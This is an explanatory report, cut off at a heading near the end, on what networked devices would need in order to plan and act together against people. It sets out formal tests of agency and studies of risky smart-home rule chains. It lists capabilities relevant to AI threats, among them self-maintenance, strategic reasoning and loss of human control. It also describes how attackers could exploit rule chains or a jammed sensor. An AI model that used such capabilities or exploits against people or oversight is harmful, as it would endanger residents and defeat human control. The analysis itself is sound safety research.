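# What networked devices would need before they could plan and act together as a threat

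## What devices, agents and plans are

Many objects in homes and cities, such as lamps, locks, cameras, electricity meters and traffic signals, contain a small computer and a network connection. Together they are usually called the internet of things. They exchange messages all day, mostly with nobody watching, and a newcomer may reasonably ask whether they could act together against people. Answering that requires distinguishing between exchanging messages, having a goal and making a plan, because many machines do the first without the other two.

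### What a networked device consists of

The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an internet of things device as one with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A sensor measures something physical, and an actuator, such as a motor, valve, heater or switch, changes something physical. A device needs only one of the two, so a networked humidity sensor in a bathroom qualifies although it cannot change anything in the room. NIST adds that a device may depend on a hub or a company's servers for some of its functions. For instance, speech recognition for a voice-controlled lamp usually runs on distant servers, and the lamp receives only a command to switch on.

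A processor, often a very small one, sits between the sensor and the radio. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) sorts devices into classes by memory. The smallest have far less than 10 kibibytes of working memory (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes) and generally need a larger device to handle secure internet traffic for them. Other microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside most cheap gadgets, have between about 10 and 1,000 kibibytes. Home routers have roughly 16 to 128 mebibytes (a mebibyte is 1,024 kibibytes), and a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer for hobbyists, has 512 to 1,024 mebibytes. Bormann does not expect the smallest classes to grow in capacity as fast as personal computers have, because their makers tend to use improvements in chips to reduce cost and power use.

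A message between devices is a short string of bytes in an agreed format. *The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Shelby, 2014) specifies a format for small devices in which each message starts with a four-byte header. The header includes the type of message, a code for the request or response, and a number for spotting duplicates. In one of Shelby's examples, one device sends "GET /temperature" and the other returns a success code and the text "22.5 C". If no acknowledgement arrives, the first device can send the request again, after a longer wait each time. A timer in the program triggers these repeats, though they may look like insistence from outside.

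The exchange does not include the reason the first device requested the temperature. That reason is in the device's program or known to whoever wrote it. The same format could carry a plan as easily as a temperature if there were a planner at each end to write and use it.

A device usually responds to a message by following a rule. In *Networks of 'Things'*, a NIST publication on the building blocks of such networks, Voas (2016) calls the block that sets off an action a "decision trigger" and says that an if-then rule describes most triggers fairly well, though not all. His simplest network is a light sensor that directly signals a smart bulb to turn on or off. The sensor and bulb fit a general definition of a distributed system that Voas borrows, in which components coordinate by passing messages and interact to achieve a common goal. But the goal, light when it is dark, belongs to the person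 who installed them, and neither device stores it.

### Four designs for an agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate case that perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems and warned against using it to divide the world into agents and everything else.

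A narrower usage is more helpful for questions about threats. In this usage, a device is a system best described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system best described by the goal its actions serve. The boundary is not sharp, but there are formal tests for it, and a thermostat is simple enough to try them on. Russell and Norvig's four designs, which they illustrated with an automated taxi, range from devices to agents.

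The simplest kind of agent is the simple reflex agent. It matches the current sensor reading against a list of condition-action rules and carries out the action of the first rule that fits, regardless of what happened earlier. A porch light that switches on when its sensor detects movement works this way.

A model-based agent, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, keeps a record of things its sensors cannot currently detect. A stretch of carpet may give the same readings whether or not the robot has covered it, so the robot needs the map to tell the difference. To keep the map current, it needs information about how the world changes by itself (dust settles, people move chairs) and what its own actions do, such as how far it travels in one second of driving. The robot still chooses its actions by fixed rules, but those rules now use the map as well as the sensor readings.

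A goal-based agent also has a description of the situation it is to bring about. When the owner tells the vacuum cleaner to clean the bathroom, the program uses the map and that destination to work out a route. If the owner names the bedroom instead, the same program produces a different route. If the program used fixed rules for where to turn, a programmer would have to replace them for every new destination.

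A goal only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A utility-based agent has a function that assigns a number to each outcome, so it can trade one aim against another and weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Suppose that charging an electric car now costs $6 and charging it after midnight costs $2, but there is a 5% chance that the owner will need the car this evening, and finding it flat would be as bad as losing $50. Waiting then has an expected cost of $2 + 0.05 × $50 = $4.50, so the charger should wait. At a 10% chance, the expected cost of waiting is $7, so it should charge at once. In both cases, either choice would meet the goal of having the car charged by morning, so that goal alone can't determine when to charge.

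### Planning and reacting

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results. In its basic form, it is a search. The planner predicts the result of each action available in the present situation, then the results of the actions that could follow, and stops when it finds a sequence that reaches the goal.

Consider a mopping robot that stands at its dock with an empty tank. The goal is a clean kitchen floor. The robot has three actions: *fill*, which works only at the dock; *drive*, which takes it from the dock to the kitchen or back; and *mop*, which works only in the kitchen with a full tank. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, only fill, drive, mop reaches the goal, and no shorter sequence does. If the robot drives first, it reaches the kitchen with an empty tank and cannot fill it there. Filling the tank doesn't clean the floor, so a planner chooses it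 only because it makes mopping possible two steps later.

A search like this grows quickly as steps are added. If ten actions are available at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences, so practical planners need shortcuts that rule out most of them without examining them.

Now suppose a programmer gives the robot three rules. If it is at the dock with an empty tank, it fills; at the dock with a full tank, it drives; and in the kitchen with a full tank, it mops. The robot makes the same three moves in the same order, so an onlooker could not tell the two versions apart, but here the programmer did the search in advance and stored only the answer. Russell and Norvig make a similar point with a clock built to reset itself on the day its owner flies to Australia. The clock behaves successfully, but the intelligence seems to belong to its designer.

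The two versions behave differently when circumstances change. If the dock loses its water supply and the robot can fill its tank only in the bathroom, a planner with that fact in its model finds a new sequence of actions, while the rules keep sending the robot to fill at the dry dock. Rules are fast, need little computation and run on very small chips, but they cannot cover every case in advance. Russell and Norvig estimate that a complete lookup table for playing chess, with an entry for every possible history of the game, would need about 35^100 entries, a number with more than 150 digits.

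### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, reason and, when given tools, act. It takes in a stretch of text, produces a likely continuation one fragment at a time, and then stops until someone supplies more text. It becomes an agent when it is given tools and a loop. An ordinary program around the model provides the tools by treating certain outputs as commands, such as a request to fetch a web page, run a piece of code or switch off a heater, and carrying them out. In the loop, that program adds the result of each command to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text begins with the instruction "make the living room comfortable for reading". The model may request the temperature, receive "16 C", produce a command that turns up the heating, and go on to the lamps. The goal is a sentence in the text, and it influences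 the model as long as the model is still given that sentence or a note of it from a file. Changing the sentence changes the behaviour, which is the flexibility that Russell and Norvig attributed to goal-based designs. It is often hard to tell from a model's output whether it predicts outcomes, as the mopping planner does, or reproduces plans that resemble ones in its training text. The model commonly runs on servers far from the house, and the heater receives the same kind of commands as any other heater.

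### Seven capabilities

Seven capabilities bear on what a machine, or a group of machines, could do against people.

- A persistent goal is one that keeps guiding action over time, through interruptions and setbacks. A vacuum cleaner that returns to the bathroom after someone has carried it off has one in a small way. The porch light has none.
- Planning is the search over predicted outcomes that the mopping robot illustrates.
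- Strategic reasoning is planning that takes into account how others, including defenders, will respond. Nobody opposes the mopping robot. If the household kept unplugging its dock, a strategic planner would have to predict that too, and its search would branch on the people's moves as well as the robot's.
- Coordination is the fitting together of several systems' actions, whether or not any of them has a joint plan. The light sensor and the bulb coordinate in this sense, and so do two robots that divide the rooms of a house between them by negotiation.
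- Actuator control is command over parts that change the physical world. A planner can have it directly, through motors of its own, or indirectly, by sending commands that other machines accept.
- Host compute is the processors and memory on which a planner runs, whether its own, rented or stolen. A fairly small language model, with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one byte each, fills about a gigabyte. That is roughly all the memory of the larger Raspberry Pis in Bormann's scheme, more than seven times that of the best-equipped routers, and about a hundred thousand times that of a 10-kibibyte microcontroller.
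- Self-maintenance is the ability to keep running despite removal, breakdown or loss of power, by copying, repair or resupply. A vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock to recharge has a sliver of it, so long as somebody pays the electricity bill and changes the brushes.

These capabilities do not all have to be in the same machine, and a person can supply some of them. In a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that carry out an operator's commands, the operator supplies the goal and the plan. In each case, therefore, who supplied the goal has to be determined separately from which capabilities the machines had.

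### Three degrees of harm

In this report, "threat" covers three levels of harm. Local harm affects a home or a firm, such as a heater that starts a fire, a lock that opens for a burglar, or a company that loses its records. Large-scale disruption cuts off a region's internet or power. Catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

The scale measures outcomes, not intent. A botched software update and a hostile planner could both black out a region, and either event would count as large-scale disruption. Some boundaries between categories are unclear. A long power cut in a cold winter kills people, and with enough deaths it would count as a catastrophe, but there is no agreed threshold.

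## A thermostat: when a device counts as an agent

A basic thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting on the dial, and off otherwise. That rule describes the thermostat completely, so it should count as a device. But "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" describes it about as well, and that description gives it a goal, as if it were an agent. If something this simple fits both descriptions, the difference between devices and agents must be defined more exactly before anyone can apply it to routers or drones.

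### The physical and intentional stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated such descriptions as methods of prediction, which he called stances. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss two of them in *Agents and Devices*. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a system will do from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. They leave out Dennett's design stance, in which people predict what a thing will do from its intended function, as they do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works.

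An observer can take either stance toward anything, and the better one is whichever predicts more with less effort. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a contrasting case, an object that rolls down a mountain and keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. Such an object would start to look as if it wanted to be lower. For a chess program, looking for a strong move is a better way to predict its next move than tracing currents through the processor.

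Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between a device and an agent, because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state.

### Turning the stances into a calculation

The test that Orseau and colleagues propose starts from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. The observer then compares two families of explanation. A device model consists of rules that map inputs to outputs. An agent model consists of goals, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action toward its goal. Each model assigns a probability to the recorded behaviour; call these probabilities Md for the device model and Mg for the agent model. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

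P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

The test used a small simulated grid in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that picks its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell give 24 contexts, and with four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons.

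Neither model demands perfection. The device model allows any mixture of moves in each context and treats all mixtures as equally likely beforehand. For each context that the triangle has visited, this gives

3! × (the factorials of the counts of each move, multiplied together) / (visits + 3)!

and Md is the product of these numbers over all contexts. The agent model assumes an unknown error rate, anywhere between 0 and 1, and averages over all of them. For a goal with exactly one best move at every step, a path of T steps of which k were best has probability

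(1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The factor of 1/3 is there because a mistaken step could have gone in any of three directions. Mg is the average of this number over the four balloons.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right across open floor, and each is the single best move toward the red balloon and a wrong move for the other three. If the red balloon is the goal, the steps have probability 1/11. It is one of four possible goals, so it contributes 1/44 to Mg. The other balloons add about one in a million. For the device model, all ten steps fall in one context (empty cell ahead, last move to the right), so Md is 6 × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 13/15, about 87%. This calculation groups the first step with the others, but that step has no previous move and so belongs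 in its own context. Counting it separately lowers Md to 1/880 and raises the probability to 95%.

A different path can change the verdict a good deal, as two further cases from the same formulas show.

| Ten steps | Mg | Md | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, every step best for one balloon | 1/44 | 1/286 | 87% |
| Five right, then five up through a gap, every step best for one balloon | 1/44 | 1/17,640 | 99.8% |
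| Straight, every step wrong for all four balloons | 1/649,539 | 1/286 | 0.04% |

In the second row, the way ahead is still clear when the triangle turns up through the gap. This fits the agent model, since the turn is the next best move. It fits the device model badly because the same context has now produced two different moves, right five times and up once. In the third row, the triangle might be moving down a dead-end corridor away from all the balloons. Under the agent model, that can only be ten mistakes in a row, while a single rule, "keep going", explains all ten moves. The probability that the triangle is a device is therefore above 99.9%.

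The published trials follow the same pattern. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device model by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent model by about 900 to one. For 100 steps of random moves, the calculation gave the device model a probability of 92%, though neither model described the moves well. The calculation has no third option for behaviour that fits neither model, so a result of "device" may mean only that the agent model fitted slightly worse.

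Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat only informally, but their formulas are easy to adapt to it. Suppose it has two possible readings, too cold and warm enough, and two actions, on and off. If it responds correctly to ten readings of each kind, the device model assigns this record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. For an observer who considers four possible target temperatures, only one of them within the range of the readings, the agent model assigns it about 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84, which makes the thermostat 59% likely to be an agent. With eight possible targets, that figure drops to 42%. This is close to what Dennett's remark would suggest. More readings raise both figures, to 93% and 86% after a hundred of each kind, but the rise comes from a detail of the set-up, which is that the device model has to estimate a separate error rate for each kind of reading and the agent model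 only one.

### Agents that change their minds

People often switch goals partway, and a model that allows only one goal per path handles this badly. In another of the trials, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the path, so a lower score is better and each extra point means a probability about 2.7 times smaller. The device model scored 64.5 and the single-goal agent model 92.1. Those scores would make the triangle a device by odds of about a trillion to one, because half its journey looks like a mistake whichever balloon the observer takes to be the goal.

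Their remedy is a switching prior, which allows the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(t + 1). That is 1 in 11 at the tenth step and 1 in 101 at the hundredth. With this prior, the agent model scored 30.3 and beat the device model by hundreds of trillions to one. The penalty is small for an agent that never switches, because the chance of keeping one goal through *t* steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1). Frequent changes carry a large penalty. Without it, an observer could explain any path by assuming a new goal at every step, and everything would look like an agent.

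The switching prior therefore gives a rough measure of how long a goal lasts, and the longer the behaviour has served one goal, the lower the probability the model assigns to a change. This covers only part of what this report means by persistence, because a persistent goal must also survive interruptions and setbacks, and nobody interrupted the triangle. An observer can't tell from a record of undisturbed movement whether a system would find another way round a blocked corridor or is replaying a stored route, just as an onlooker couldn't tell the planning mop from the rule-following one until the dock ran dry. The observer has to change the system's surroundings and see how it responds.

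### The causal criterion

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on that kind of experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

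Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Stepping right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and stepping left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after the cheese will start stepping left. It will also step left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that three steps out of four go the wrong way, because stepping left is then the best way to end up on the right.

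Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooling unit would have reversed the rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They think simple agents generally get much of their goal-directedness from whoever or whatever made them. The thermostat's goal came from both the resident, who chose 20 degrees, and the designers, who chose the rule that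 uses that number.

A thermostat that measured how long the room takes to warm up, and started earlier when the heater was weak, would be an intermediate case, because it would adapt to one change in what its actions do. It would still fail if it were connected to a cooling unit, unless its program allowed for "on" making the room colder.

Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of the agents-and-devices test. First, a system with very few possible behaviours provides too little evidence. In the grid world, for example, after a single step that is best for one balloon and wrong for the others, both models give that step a probability of exactly 1/4, so the odds stay even. Second, the test is based only on what the system did, so something that does the right thing by accident, like the rock, may pass. Their own criterion deals with both problems but requires much more. The experimenter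 must be able to change what the actions lead to, and the system must have some way of noticing the change.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Both approaches sort a system into one of two categories, though the agents-and-devices test attaches a probability to the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It starts from the same idea of Dennett's and measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

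A mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal chance, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The model used to predict the mouse assumes that it pursues the cheese with some level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which keeps out other assumptions. The best such prediction gives "toward" a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if the mouse always went to the cheese, and zero if it moved at random.

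If a room is too cold half the time and its thermostat always responds correctly, the thermostat scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision for goal-directedness with respect to room temperature. If the heater runs out of fuel, the score falls to zero, even though the thermostat clicks on and off as before. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed toward an outcome it cannot affect. An ordinary thermostat comes out near even odds in the agents-and-devices test, fails the causal criterion unless its designers count as part of it, and gets the maximum score for goal-directedness while its heater works. I don't think any of the three tests is simply mistaken, because they measure different properties: how short a description is, whether behaviour adapts, and how well a goal predicts behaviour.

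The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this by enlarging the target area in a grid world and scoring a program that moved perfectly toward it. The program scored 37.8 with one target square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Apart from the small rise at four squares, success at an easier task was weaker evidence of a goal. The same applies to a thermostat set to keep a room between 5 and 35 degrees in a mild climate. The room would stay in that range anyway, so its temperature record is almost no evidence of what the thermostat is for.

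MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is how heavily the result depends on the outcomes the observer chooses to look at. If the observer allows a system's own outputs to count as goals, any system that follows a fixed rule is perfectly goal-directed toward them. A motion-activated porch light would then have the goal of being on whenever something moves. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They also note that a score from one setting may not carry over to another.

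### Objections

#### The verdict depends on the observer

The thermostat's probability of being an agent fell from 59% to 42% because the observer considered more targets, though the thermostat itself hadn't changed. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the result a subjective probability that is meant to include the observer's background knowledge. The causal criterion also depends on the observer, since Kenton and colleagues note that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables someone has put into the model.

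How much this matters depends on how much behaviour the observer sees. With 400 candidate balloons instead of four, the observer would need to see 47 straight steps toward one of them before the odds favoured "agent". A longer record overcomes this delay. A goal missing from the list is a worse problem. If the triangle is heading for a door and the list contains only balloons, more steps may make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

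The observer also has to decide where the system ends. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, but Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), argues that there was no accepted formal way to identify such a system. For a thermostat, the system could be the box on the wall, the box with its heater, or the box, heater and designers together. The causal criterion gives different answers for the box alone and for the box with its designers. The choice is harder for networks. In a smart home, for example, the question is whether all the devices together could be one agent.

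#### A reactive network can look like an agent

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game go, combined a search through possible moves with a policy network that proposes a move for a given position. The network plays at a high level even without the search. It doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it maps a position to a move as a thermostat maps a temperature to a switch setting. But describing it mechanically means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. Orseau and colleagues say that such a system may strongly invite the intentional stance.

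I think this shows a limit on what we can infer from passing the test, more than a failure of the test itself. The intentional description predicts the network's moves, and an opponent would be foolish to ignore it, but it doesn't show that the network would cope if the rules changed. Suppose the rules changed so that the player with less territory wins. A program that searches could use the new rule at once, whereas a network with fixed weights would keep playing for territory until someone retrained it. Kenton and colleagues would say that the training process is the agent here and that the finished network, in general, is not. *Interrogating artificial agency*, which uses ChatGPT as its example, reaches the compatible conclusion, by another route, that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence about both its behaviour and its architecture.

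#### Tomasello's objection

In his abstract for *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes organisms that work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to do so in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he proposes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans: goal-directed in early vertebrates, intentional in early mammals, rational in early apes, and shared in early humans. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that people trying to make AI more human-like could learn from this sequence.

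The You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an online encyclopedia entry, attributes to Tomasello the stronger claim that a thermostat has goal-directed agency and a large language model does not. On this account, the thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, while the language model waits for a prompt, answers it and stops. This attribution needs caution, because the same site's entry on Tomasello has him likening language models to thermostats and contrasting both with living agents. A thermostat also fits his own wording only in part. It has a target and receives feedback, but it can only switch a single action on or off, so it makes no informed decision about how to reach the target.

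The objection has some force against the agents-and-devices test, which ignores whether a system checks its own results. It applies best to a bare language model that answers one question at a time. Once a program around the model carries out its commands and feeds the results back, the combination does sense, compare and act, and the Field Guide reports that Tomasello allows for something like this in future systems. Such a system still differs from a brain in its origins. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that brains are built for feedback control and make predictions as a by-product, whereas developers train language models to predict text and add the means of control afterwards. That is a reason to expect weak spots where the model joins the added controls, but it doesn't show that the combination has no goal. How well a language model keeps to a goal over a long task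 needs to be tested in experiments on models in charge of real equipment.

### Competence, reach and harm

Classifying a system as an agent, even confidently, does not show much about how well it performs. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and it still counted as an agent by a wide margin. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese and one that always runs toward it, because it records how strongly behaviour depends on an outcome and ignores the direction. Nothing in these grid worlds opposed the system being tested, so a triangle could pass every trial without being able to reason strategically.

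What a system can control does not depend on how agent-like it is. A go-playing network may be the most agent-like system in this section, but it can only propose where to put a stone. The thermostat controls a boiler, though it barely qualifies as an agent.

The harm a thermostat can do depends more on the boiler it controls than on whether it counts as an agent. If its switch sticks in the "on" position, the heating runs whatever the temperature, and in a badly protected system this could cause a fire. By every test described here, the broken thermostat is less of an agent than the working one, because its behaviour no longer depends on the temperature.

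## A smart home: devices that exchange messages without a shared plan

A conventional thermostat reads its own sensor and switches the boiler on and off. In a smart home, the sensor, the rule for when to act and the switch are often in three different devices, and a message from one device can trigger several others. The devices have no shared plan, although their activity can look like teamwork to a visitor.

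### From motion sensor to lamp

When someone walks into a kitchen, a motion sensor changes a stored bit from 0 to 1. In Matter, a common standard for home devices, a 1 in that position means "occupied". The sensor reports the new value to the hub, the small computer that links the devices in the house, because somebody set it up that way. *Reporting*, a guide by the chip maker Microchip to an older standard called Zigbee, describes how a user configures which readings an occupancy sensor sends to the coordinator, the device that runs the network.

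The hub's software records the change as an event and checks it against a list of rules. *Understanding automations*, from the manual for Home Assistant, a popular home hub program, divides a rule into a trigger, a condition and an action. Its example is "When Paulus arrives home and it is after sunset: Turn the lights on". Paulus's arrival is the trigger, its being after sunset is the condition, and turning the lights on is the action. A short rule is enough for the kitchen, much like the one in Home Assistant's *Creating an automation blueprint*, which turns on the light when the kitchen motion sensor's state changes to "on".

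The hub then sends a command. ShaneQi (2023) published an example from a home server in *The matter-server log of simply turning on a light*. The command contains numbers for the device, the part of the device concerned, and the kind of function, along with the word "On". The field for further information is empty.

No step in this sequence predicts anything. If the bulb has burnt out, the hub still sends "On" every time someone walks in. If the lamp is connected through a smart plug and the resident plugs in a fan instead, movement in the kitchen starts the fan. The rule therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' criterion, as the thermostat did.

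The devices have no joint goal either. The sensor would send the same report in a house without lamps, and the lamp would obey the same command from a phone. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe home automation as "a collection of reactive control policies", each of which somebody wrote for a narrow purpose. That purpose belongs to a person, as it does with Voas's light sensor and bulb.

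### Three sensors that agree on a number

Rules without goals can still produce a good deal of coordination. Suppose three temperature sensors in a large room read 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each has a link to the other two. In every round, each sensor broadcasts its value and then adjusts it by a fixed rule, a procedure that *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) sets out in general form. In its simplest version the rule is

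x_i becomes x_i + e × the sum of (x_j − x_i)

where x_i is the sensor's own value, the x_j are the values it received, and e is a small constant, here 0.25. The first sensor moves to 18 + 0.25 × (2 + 7) = 20.25. The second moves to 20 + 0.25 × (−2 + 5) = 20.75, and the third to 25 + 0.25 × (−7 − 5) = 22. Further rounds bring them closer together.

| Round | First sensor | Second sensor | Third sensor |
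|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 20.75 | 22 |
| 2 | 20.81 | 20.94 | 21.25 |
| 3 | 20.95 | 20.98 | 21.06 |

The sensors converge on 21, the average of their three starting values. Whatever one sensor gains across a link, the sensor at the other end loses, so the total stays at 63. In this arrangement, each round also cuts every sensor's distance from 21 by three quarters. No sensor held 21 at the start, and none needs a count of the sensors. *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging* treats the exact average as the guaranteed result of such algorithms.

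Engineers call the members of these networks "agents", in the broad sense that Russell and Norvig gave the word. Yet none of the sensors seeks agreement, as changing the constant e shows. *Graph and Network Theory in Physics* (2013) says that the rule reaches agreement on any connected network if e is above zero and below 1 divided by the largest number of links at any one member, which here means below 0.5. That limit is conservative, and these three sensors would still reach agreement with any positive e below two thirds. With e at 0.8, the first round gives 25.2, 22.4 and 15.4, and the second gives 15.12, 19.04 and 28.84. The sensors are applying the same rule while their values swing further apart, and nothing in the rule checks whether the gap is closing.

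A fault in one sensor can also make the others wrong. If the third sensor jams and broadcasts 25 in every round, the other two drift up to 25. An attacker who controlled that sensor could choose the number the other two settle on without tampering with them.

### Chains that nobody wrote

Somebody designed the averaging rule so that the sensors would work well together, but in most homes nobody plans how the apps will interact. A resident installs one app to turn on a heater in the evening and another to open a window when the room gets too warm. Although neither app's code refers to the other, the heater warms the room, the window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on again.

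Wang, Datta and colleagues, in *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, distinguish two ways rules link up. In explicit chaining, one rule's action is directly another rule's trigger. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and a second that locks the door when the lights come on, so a fire can trap the residents. In implicit chaining, the rules are linked through something they share, such as the temperature of the room. These links are harder to find because they are not in the software.

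Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, built a program called IoTMon to look for both kinds. It extracted triggers and actions from the code of apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home platform, and used the apps' descriptions to work out which physical quantities they involved. It then paired every action with every trigger that shared a quantity or a system setting. Of 185 official apps, 135 yielded usable rules, and these could form 162 different chains. The program scored a chain as risky if it combined quantities in ways that ordinary single apps did not. It flagged 48 chains. Ding and Hu checked these by hand and judged 37 to be risky, which is 23% of all the chains found. In the chain with the highest score, a change in the home's mode turns on a switch. If the switch powers a heater and the heater gives off smoke, the smoke alarm responds, which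 can open windows and unlock doors.

Such totals depend heavily on what counts as a link. *IoTGaze* (2020), which covers 183 SmartThings apps, attributes 127 potential chains to the light switch alone. The totals also count chains that look possible from the code, which doesn't show where devices are placed. A heater can't trigger a temperature sensor two rooms away. For *IOTSAFE* (2021), Ding, Hu and Cheng ran the devices in a three-room test home and watched which sensors responded. Of 130 interactions that looked possible from the code, 39 (30%) happened.

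Live testing can also uncover interactions that code analysis misses. Ozmen and colleagues modelled the physical effects of 39 apps in a real house with 14 actuators and six sensors. They found 16 cases in which apps together broke a safety policy, and confirmed all 16 in the house. Earlier methods found only two of them and raised 18 false alarms. In their main example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts when the resident leaves. A motion sensor detects it, and an app meant to welcome the resident home unlocks the patio door and turns on the lights and heater.

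Marghalani and colleagues assembled 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, and in one of their examples a vacuum cleaner causes a front door to unlock. They labelled 88 of the rules (43%) as conflicting with at least one other, and the conflicts affected 39 apartments. Of the 88, 38 involved contradictory commands to the same device. The other 50 depended on physical effects or on how devices were connected, as when an energy-saving rule switches off a plug that powers the security camera. The study also gives some evidence that these conflicts are hard to detect. A language model that read only the text of the rules identified 42 of the 88. When it also received a map of the devices and their physical effects, it identified 70, but its false alarms rose from 14 to 20.

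The possible harms are local but can be serious, such as a burglary, a fire with the doors locked, or a camera that is off when it is needed. Ding and colleagues describe a case that needs no attacker, in which a safety rule turns off the heater in a baby's room at 82 °F (28 °C). The heater stays hot, so the room may still reach 85 °F (29 °C) and remain there for about half an hour. A rule that reacts only to the current temperature can't account for heat the heater has yet to give off. The researchers' own system predicts how the room will change and blocks risky commands early, with nearly 96% accuracy in their tests. Its aims still come from people, through 36 policies set by users.

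Someone with a plan can exploit the same chains. A burglar who can't hack a lock may be able to take control of a cheap heater, warm the room, and wait for a household rule to open the window. Ozmen and colleagues also consider an attacker who distributes apps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. In both cases the goal comes from the attacker, and the devices' rules just happen to produce the result the attacker wants.

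How often real homes are at risk is much less certain. Wang and colleagues built plausible sets of rules from 315,393 applets on IFTTT, a service that lets people connect devices and websites with if-then rules, and found at least one potential weakness in 66% of the sets. But they had to guess which applets people install together. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected the 732 applets that 28 people were actually using. An automated check flagged about 57% of them as potentially leaking private information or giving control to the wrong person. After looking at what each applet did, the researchers judged that just over 3% of all the applets were likely to cause harm through a leak and that 8.6% posed a serious risk through loss of control. The study examined single rules, not chains, and its participants came from forums for home-automation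 enthusiasts, so it doesn't establish how common dangerous chains are. It does suggest that a count of flagged rules can overstate the danger several times over.

### One large robot

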